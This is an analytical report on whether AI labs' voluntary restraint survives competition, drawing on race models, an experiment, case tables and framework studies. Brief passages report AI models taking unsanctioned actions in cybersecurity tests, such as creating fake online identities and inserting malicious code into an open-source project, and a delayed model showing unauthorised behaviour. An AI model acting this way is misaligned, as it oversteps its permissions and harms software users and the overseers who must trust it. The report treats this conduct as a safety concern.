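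When enmity is 0.5, the risk in the table is lower if teams know about their rivals as well as themselves (full information) than if they know only about themselves (private information). Full information is more dangerous when enmity is 1 and skill matters more. For two teams with μ at 2, the risk is then 42% with full information and 33% with private information.

### Firms that can respond to each other

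In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, but real companies can speed up or slow down at any time. After Amodei's September essay, Fudenberg and Koh built a model that allows for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They wanted to find out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

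If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, constant racing is unstable, because a firm gains by pausing for a while even if its rival never slows down. If it is moderate, both firms may race or both may keep pace with safety research. Either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In one of their examples, safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. Two evenly matched firms each earn 0.400 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.345 if both race (both figures are multiples of the firm's starting rate of profit). If one firm is slightly ahead and its rival always races, the leader still earns 0.345 by racing, but only 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races again. The leader therefore earns less by slowing down alone, even though both firms would earn more if both held back.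 This is roughly the position Amodei described in September, when he wanted every company to slow down but did not yet commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

Even in the version where firms cooperate, a leader whose models are already far ahead of safety research keeps racing. Its existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so it would give up growth and still face years of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effects of information. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder when the danger is moderate, because a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest using outside evaluators who track unreleased models, as Anthropic has begun to do. The two results differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to decide how much safety to cut, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a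 rival that abandons restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model looks more like today's AI industry, in which companies release models every few months and adjust to one another. Armstrong's may better describe a final sprint, if whoever finishes first wins almost everything.

### When racing does not lower safety

Competition does not always push developers into carelessness. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careless developers work faster but may lose everything they have earned. If they work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, with a very large final prize, the result depends on the risk of such a setback:

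- Below 33%, carelessness spreads, and the developers are better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, carelessness still spreads, although all the developers would do better if everyone were careful.
- Above 78%, careful developers win.

A careless developer earns 1.5 times as much per unit of time as a careful one but keeps it only if no setback occurs. Carelessness therefore has the higher expected return when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is greater than 1, which gives the 33% threshold. In a long race, the distant prize matters less than steady income along the way, and careful strategies do better even at a risk of 60%.

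Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only when the risk of a setback is in the middle range, and could do harm when the risk is lower. But they count only what the developers gain and lose. If a setback also hurt people outside the race, carelessness would become bad for society at a much lower risk than 33%.

### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online for money. They recruited 471 people, and 340 finished. Each acted as a company racing against one randomly chosen competitor, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time.

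A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

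However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, compared with about 27 each for two who always choose Unsafe. But mutual safety is fragile, because in a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, with only about a 7% risk of a setback.

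After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. Players' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

The rival's last move best predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. The odds of that choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after it had chosen Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

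The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report a statistical effect, not separate percentages for players who were behind and ahead. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either, the chance of choosing Unsafe would be about 43% with one more step of lead and 57% with one less. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than players who were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns do not show cause and effect.

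*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, also suggests that people were mostly reacting to each other. It sorts the players into four rough types. About half started aggressively or matched their rival's moves, 39% started cautiously, and only about 6% fitted a pattern of catching up. These shares are approximate because the groups overlap a good deal. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves are faster.

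Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Its players are always Safe, always Unsafe, or copy their rival's last move after starting either Safe or Unsafe. When players closely imitate successful strategies, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy is to start Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start Safe and then copy. With these settings, the model's players choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups, according to Pham and colleagues. The real players chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model fits the data only if its players respond weakly to payoffs and often try strategies at random. Copying a rival can sustain risky play in the model, but the model is a poor guide to how much risky play to expect.

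### What the models leave out

Companies have boards, staff who may object and months to decide, unlike people playing a game for a few pounds. The results also depend heavily on who plays. When Pham and colleagues gave the game to AI language models, the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk rather than avoided it raised the share by 50 to 98 percentage points. The only detailed test of whether a model understood the game used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which often lost track of the race. The results are therefore weak evidence about AI safety, but they suggest that a company's culture could matter as much as its place in the race.

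Precautions can win customers as well as slow a team down, but Armstrong's model includes only the delay. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the effect on customers by assuming that some careless developers get caught, after which nobody adopts their products and they earn nothing. The more likely developers are to get caught, the less they gain by skipping precautions.

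Armstrong and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, assume that a disaster ruins every competitor. That may be true of a global catastrophe, but a data leak or an offensive chatbot mostly hurts the company responsible. Its rivals may even gain customers, so they have less reason to take risks to get ahead of it. In the experiment, where only winners could suffer a setback, a player facing a maximum risk of 90% could do better by staying half a step behind.

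Real companies also do not know exactly how far ahead they are. In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, if the leader thinks its lead is only 0.15, it will choose a safety level of 0.15, and the risk of disaster rises from 70% to 85%. If it instead thinks its lead is 0.45, it will choose a safety level of 0.45, and a follower that notices can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.15. The risk is then slightly above 85%, so overestimating the lead is about as dangerous in this example as underestimating it.

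## How long restraint lasted in each case and what ended it

The nine cases involve 14 precautions that companies took or were urged to take. As far as outsiders know, three were still in force in early December 2026.

| What the company held back | Rival's move | Time from that move to the reversal | Company's stated reason | Evidence that competition was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 75 days | No strong evidence of misuse | Moderate: copies had made the precaution nearly pointless |
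| OpenAI: open access to DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 37 days | Better filters | Weak: the main expansion came earlier |
| Google: its chatbot, LaMDA | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 111 days | Testers should have Bard even if it was imperfect | Strong: internal slides and messages |
| Microsoft: further training of GPT-4 before its use in Bing, as OpenAI reportedly advised | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 69 days | It had tested carefully | Moderate: Nadella spoke of a race, but work on the chatbot had already begun |
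| Anthropic: the first Claude | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 104 days | The gap with public models had narrowed | Strong: Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic: models that push the frontier (disputed) | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 12 months | Being at the frontier helps to steer AI | Moderate: Amodei dated the change to after ChatGPT |
| OpenAI: longer tests of GPT-4o | Google's conference, May 2024 | Launched a day before it | Denied cutting corners | Moderate: press reports |
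| Google: AI for weapons | OpenAI ended its general ban on military use, January 2024 | 13 months | Global competition for AI leadership | Moderate: Google probably also meant rival countries |
| Anthropic: training without adequate safeguards (pledge to pause) | No single launch | Dropped 29 months after the pledge | The least careful developers would set the pace | Strong: Anthropic's own account |
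| Anthropic: general release of a Mythos-class model | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | About 47 days | Safeguards were now robust enough | Weak: it followed an announced plan |
| OpenAI: training in August and September 2026 | None known | Resumed after about two weeks and about six days | Stronger safeguards | Weak |
| Anthropic: two military uses | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, February 2026 | Still held | Unreliable weapons, outdated surveillance law | No reversal |
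| Google: a general face recognition service | Amazon and Microsoft already sold one in 2018 | Still held at the end of 2025 | Unsettled technical and policy questions | No reversal |
| Anthropic: its next pretraining run | None known | Still held | A higher standard of alignment and security | No reversal |

Five of these precautions kept a finished model from the public, and each ended between 37 and 111 days after a rival released something comparable. The gaps were shortest for DALL·E 2 and Claude Mythos, where the evidence of competitive pressure is weakest, and longest for LaMDA and the first Claude, where it is strongest, so a short gap is poor evidence that competition was the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic were already widening access to DALL·E 2 and Mythos in stages, so the next stage was bound to come soon after some rival's launch. Google took longer to respond to ChatGPT because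 it first had to turn LaMDA, an internal system, into a product.

### How competition wears restraint down

A company that won't release a product may lose the people who built it. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 because it would not launch their chatbot, and founded a competitor. Yet Google kept LaMDA closed for another year, so their departure did not end its restraint. Staff can also leave because a company is moving too fast. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior figures in safety and alignment. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. The effect of resignations probably depends on which employees a company most needs to keep.

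Executives can also overrule the people who review a model, as Gennai did when her team advised against launching Bard. In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. But AI executives were also due at the White House that day, so OpenAI had a political reason to look careful.

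In most companies, a reviewer's influence depends on the executives' goodwill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven for internal audits. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, clearly described a board committee responsible for AI risk.

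Companies sometimes time their releases around a rival's schedule. The best example is GPT-4o, because OpenAI reportedly cut its tests short to launch before Google's conference. However, Google kept its own image generators closed when Stable Diffusion came out, which counts against this explanation.

Companies also judge a model's risk against what others have already released. This reasoning helped end the restriction on GPT-2, and it has since entered formal policy. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, unlike the previous version, allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's argument for such rules, which is that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But a company doesn't have to reason this way. OpenAI kept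 DALL·E 2's filters after Stability AI had released a comparable model with a filter that users could adjust.

### Rewriting the promise

A company can also change the promise itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks to measure how common this is. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes too, the share falls to a little under half.

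Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of material changes, the company did not say clearly which commitment had changed and in which direction. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling in pace from one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. Even Anthropic, which explained at length why it had dropped its pledge, did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision.

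Zhu does not infer that companies hid these changes on purpose. The figures do not show that competition caused the changes, since a company may weaken a rule because it was badly designed. AI models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu independently coded the changes. The second set of AI coders agreed well on whether commitments had weakened, but less well on how clearly companies had disclosed the changes.

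Some revisions, including Google DeepMind's next one, strengthened more commitments than they weakened. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down over Astra, and it did. This is the best evidence that a conditional promise can hold once its condition is met.

### Investors

Investors can make it harder for a company to wait. Anthropic is the clearest example, because it could hardly take investors' money after its ambitious 2023 pitch and then stay behind its competitors.

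OpenAI's pause in August 2026 counts against this explanation. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) relayed reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had reported revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI slowed down despite this pressure, though Altman said it still expected to release new models soon. Freedman expected how long such efforts last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

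### Other reasons for a reversal

Better safeguards explain some reversals more convincingly than others. OpenAI gave no figures for the filters it said had made DALL·E 2 safe to open. It described its first training pause of 2026 in more detail. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume, and moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. Many other tasks were still on hold in mid-August. If this account is accurate, the restart followed the security work more closely than it followed any competitor, although those safeguards later proved too weak.

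New evidence about risk has led companies both to relax restraint and to tighten it. OpenAI cited the lack of visible misuse when it released GPT-2. The evidence in 2026 was more alarming. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A person familiar with the matter said the Hugging Face attack had started a wider change in how the labs thought about building more powerful models safely. Competition was at least as intense as in 2023, so it does not always outweigh other concerns.

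A company may also hold back a product because it is not ready. This was partly true of LaMDA, which lacked the training that made ChatGPT usable. Yicai reported that online commenters had a similar suspicion about OpenAI's pause and asked whether labs would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later, so Astra's training probably had not gone badly, but outsiders cannot rule that out for the larger run that OpenAI kept on hold.

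Governments have also pushed companies toward both less restraint and more. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use, while in June another part of the government forced the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5. OpenAI seems to have decided on its own to delay Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

### What the lasting limits have in common

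The two limits that have lasted longest despite a rival's competing offer each cover a narrow use. Google could refuse to sell face recognition, and Anthropic could refuse two military uses, while still selling their other products and training new models. Narrow limits may be easier to keep, but Google dropped its weapons pledge, which was also a limit on use.

When companies began selling products they had withheld, they often kept some restrictions, such as the filters on DALL·E 2 and Claude Fable 5 and the consent checks on cloned voices. This makes commercial sense, because refusing to sell loses every interested customer to competitors, while a filter or consent check loses only some of them.

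The nine cases suggest this pattern but cannot establish it. Most involve the same four companies, and three of the reversals in the table were largely responses to one event, the launch of ChatGPT. There are also about as many possible explanations as cases, and several usually fit the same reversal. Some limits have also been tested harder than others.

### Cases that never become public

The known cases underrepresent private decisions that lasted. When a company privately decides not to build a model and never does, journalists have no release or reversal to report. Google's unannounced withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest nearly went unreported. If such decisions are common and usually last, restraint holds more often than these cases suggest.

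Quiet reversals are also missing. Companies have more reason to announce a precaution than to announce its end. OpenAI publicised its decision to withhold Voice Engine much more than its later sale of custom voices. Zhu found that companies disclose weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones, which suggests that this is a general habit. These omissions make restraint look more durable than it is, but nobody knows whether they outweigh the unpublicised cases in which restraint held.

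The choice of companies adds another bias. A lab that always waited might never have raised enough money to reach the frontier, and so would not appear among the companies here. The cases are therefore mainly evidence about firms willing to compete hard enough to stay near the frontier.

### Studies of voluntary commitments

One way to reduce this bias is to start from a fixed list of promises and check every company that made them. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which covers 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the American government, most of them in 2023. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored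 zero on protecting their model weights.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence, or received credit for a process that has little effect. Google was one of only two companies to get credit for empowering its trust and safety teams, partly because it includes their assessments in its launch preparations. Google may have improved its process since it launched Bard, but conducting a review does not show that anyone acts on its findings. The commitments also covered matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and did not require a company to withhold a dangerous model.

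Companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty eventually agreed to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework. The published frameworks were mostly vague. Stelling and colleagues scored them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, 34%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best provision from each of the others, so much of the weakness was avoidable. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause, so a company could hardly break its commitment.

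Even a precise framework is useful only if the company follows it, and little is known about whether companies do. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of compliance, partly because most frameworks were recent and no standard audit existed. Several leading developers had voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long term was limited.

Experts consider competition a serious danger in itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks, in which each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance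 of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued, and about 7% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken.

The fall of about ten percentage points was among the largest for any risk. The experts may have thought racing unusually easy to reduce, and the fall may also only reflect the high starting figure. Saeri and colleagues did not specify which precautions they meant, so some experts may have imagined binding laws and others voluntary promises. The estimates also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths but also financial losses above $100 billion.

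## Whether holding back delayed progress or gave others the lead

When a company holds back, a more capable model may arrive later, or another company may release one at almost the same time. The outcome depends first on the company's lead. Suppose the leading lab would reach some level of capability L months before its nearest rival. If the leader pauses for P months and the rival stays on schedule, the pause delays the frontier by L or P months, whichever is shorter.

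If a lab with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and is still about six weeks ahead when it resumes. If it pauses for six months instead, it delays the frontier by only three months, because a rival then catches up and sets the pace, and the lab ends up three months behind. If a lab is already a month behind and pauses for six weeks, the pause does not delay the frontier, and the lab ends up two and a half months behind.

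A pause by a trailing lab can still matter, because it lengthens the leader's lead. If the top two labs both stop for six months, the delay in frontier progress depends on how far behind the third lab is. Each lab that joins a pause can therefore lengthen the delay, up to the time the best lab outside the pause needs to catch up.

### How far apart the labs are

The top labs are too close together for one of them to delay progress much by holding back alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took the lead in early 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than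 a model's, because a company can replace its own model at the top, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 Pro passed GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026.

Users only slightly prefer one leading company's best model to another's. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 22-point gap between Anthropic in first place and OpenAI in fourth means people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score in late November and called the frontier a "two-horse race".

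If the American companies slowed down together, their lead over Chinese labs and over developers who publish their models' weights would limit how much they could slow. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a closed model on public sale first matched the score of the best downloadable one. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a much wider gap on those with private questions, perhaps because developers cannot tune their models to them. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, the researcher Nathan Lambert gives the widest range for the gap.

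| Models | Estimated gap behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese), December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, first months of 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
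| Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, historically | 6 to 18 months | Interconnects |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The estimates also depend on when they are made. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its maker, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and the gap has grown daily since. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 in October on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both on 53.

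By most of these figures, a joint American pause would gain three to ten months. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than nearly all of these figures, so it would probably require China to slow down too.

Anthropic's six-week delay would set the frontier back by less than six weeks. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level, the frontier slips only by the shorter of their delays. OpenAI lost about 20 days of training to its two halts in August and September, so the two companies may have delayed the frontier by about three weeks, provided that Google was not ahead of both. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Unless other companies matched the extension, its main effect would be to put Anthropic behind. The article also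 notes that, a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If a rival speeds up during a pause, the pausing company loses some of the lead that makes the pause useful.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Rivals learn from the leader's products, so the simple rule is wrong to assume that they work at the same speed whatever the leader does. In July 2026 Anthropic complained that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If that is right, withholding a model also slows the companies that would have trained on its answers. Suppose a rival needs three months to match a model it can query and six months to match one it cannot. Withholding the model for six months then delays the public frontier by six months,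 while the rule predicts a delay of three.

A launch can also attract investors and new competitors, so a company that waits may delay their arrival as well as its own product. But waiting can strengthen rivals if the company's staff or customers move to them.

A company that holds back may also lose influence over rules and industry habits, though the loss may be small. Anthropic set an example with its safety framework in 2023, when its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

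The rule also treats a delayed release the same as a pause in training, although a company that delays only the release may even speed up its research. OpenAI's staff were using Astra while the public waited for it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release, and that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him and adds that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day. Sottiaux was promoting a product, and the plans he mentioned were for other products, so this is weak evidence about the pace of research.

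### Google's wait for a chatbot

Google demonstrated LaMDA 18 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so Google's caution after the demonstration could have delayed public access to such a chatbot by at most 18 months. Any delay was probably shorter, because LaMDA lacked the training that made ChatGPT usable. According to Lemoine, Google was already considering a launch by May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

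Google's caution delayed public access much more than it delayed research. The company kept training language models and publishing its methods, which OpenAI built on. To slow the technology down, Google would have had to withhold its papers as well as its chatbot. It began withholding papers only in 2023, for competitive reasons.

Google lost the lead in chatbots but later caught up in model quality. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index on 18 November 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, scoring 153.4 against 150.5 for the best earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it about three weeks later. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was level with GPT-6 Astra on the scores Willison quoted. Not everyone considers the recovery complete, since Parekh describes a two-horse race that excludes Google.

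Pichai has compared Google's late start in chatbots with earlier late entries that succeeded, such as YouTube, according to The Free Press Journal. But Google had its own chips, a large research staff and enough money to buy back Shazeer's team. A start-up that fell three years behind might not have survived long enough to catch up, so Google's recovery is weak evidence that a smaller lab could recover from a pause.

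### What ChatGPT set off

ChatGPT's launch is the best evidence that one release can change other companies' schedules, because Google's internal slides and Anthropic's explanations link the launches of Bard and Claude to competitors' products.

If OpenAI had waited, another company would probably have launched a popular chatbot eventually, since Google and Anthropic already had working ones. Pichai's guess of about nine months is the only estimate from someone who would have made the decision at Google. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by months rather than years. But Anthropic was waiting for someone else to go first, and Nemade thought Google would have kept waiting too, so the two companies might have held each other back for longer than either expected.

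The effect on investment is harder to isolate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with the group's earlier projection. Nobody knows how much these companies would have spent if OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 later.

Measured AI progress did not speed up until about 16 months after ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the April change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. That is a good alternative explanation,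 but it does not rule out ChatGPT's influence. Some of the money ChatGPT attracted may have paid for this research, and it takes time to turn money into data centres and experiments.

### Forecasts about GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict such effects before it released GPT-4. In its *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, the company worried that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

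OpenAI asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how changing GPT-4's launch date, publicity and sales method would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI called its method experimental and did not name the indicators or publish the size of the predicted effects. It also said it had learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, that quiet publicity has limited effect when a product offers new abilities that people can easily use. A separate analysis found that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through higher demand for competing products in other countries.

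OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. No model overtook it on Epoch AI's index for about a year. Subtracting the delay from that lead, OpenAI could have waited and still been about six months ahead. The public frontier would have been delayed by the full six months, or by more if GPT-4's success was what made rivals hurry. OpenAI would have given up half a year of revenue from the model, and it could not have known then that its lead would last so long.

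OpenAI's six months of testing probably delayed public access to frontier AI capabilities almost as much as it delayed GPT-4's release. The difference was the five weeks in which Bing's users had an early version of the model.

Amodei thinks models in 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to be worthwhile, but some useful work remained to be done on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. It did not have the final version and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that the centre would need to run experiments with the final version and with further training before anyone could judge these risks reliably. A few more weeks might have been enough for those experiments.

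### If Anthropic had released Claude in 2022

Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude resembles the example of a six-month pause with a three-month lead. About three months before ChatGPT launched, Anthropic decided not to release the model. It opened Claude to customers about six months after that decision. By the simple rule that a pause delays progress only until a competitor catches up, Anthropic delayed the arrival of a capable public chatbot by about three months, and then OpenAI took the lead. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that waiting had "real commercial consequences, but set the culture of the company".

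Claude might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if Anthropic had released it earlier. Anthropic was small and little known to the public, and it may not have had the computing power to serve millions of people for free.

If Claude had caught on, however, OpenAI would have faced a competitor just as it began testing GPT-4. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out that November partly because it feared that a rival would launch first, so competition from Claude might also have led it to cut short its six months of work on GPT-4. This is speculative, but Anthropic's restraint may have protected another company's safety testing, a benefit not captured by measuring the delay in months.

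The commercial cost to Anthropic of holding back did not last. In November 2026, Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, compared with about $70 billion for OpenAI. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison.

### Two views of what waiting achieves

Karnofsky, who defended Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, is close to the view that a pause by one company only changes who leads. The narrow gaps between labs and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview both support this view. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced that model, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 161.0 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June. Anthropic's caution seems to have kept this level of general ability from the public for little more than two weeks, although it gave defenders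 a longer head start with the model's cyber skills. If a pause by one company only changes who leads, it can even do harm, because the lead may go to a company that takes fewer precautions.

Losing the lead need not be bad for safety if a careful competitor takes it. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI would have to decide that a rival deserved its help, and by late 2026 no lab was publicly offering to stand aside for another.

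Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's racing pushes other labs to race. If he is right, a leader that slows down might also slow its rivals, and could delay progress by longer than its lead. Amodei's belief that withholding Claude gave the world a few extra months also supports the idea that waiting can delay progress, as do the forecasts OpenAI commissioned. The best historical evidence is how quickly Google and Anthropic changed their plans after ChatGPT. Both also recovered from their late starts, so companies may overestimate how much they would lose by waiting.

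There is better evidence that restraint delayed products than that it delayed research. Google and Anthropic probably delayed public chatbots by several months. But the labs' known training pauses have lasted only weeks, and no one has shown that withholding a product slowed the development of stronger models.

### Data that would decide between them

Public test scores are too imprecise to reveal a short delay. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 to 161.3 between August 2025 and April 2026, or about two points every six weeks. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is about 12 points wide. Even if Anthropic's delay sets the whole frontier back by six weeks, the index is unlikely to show it clearly.

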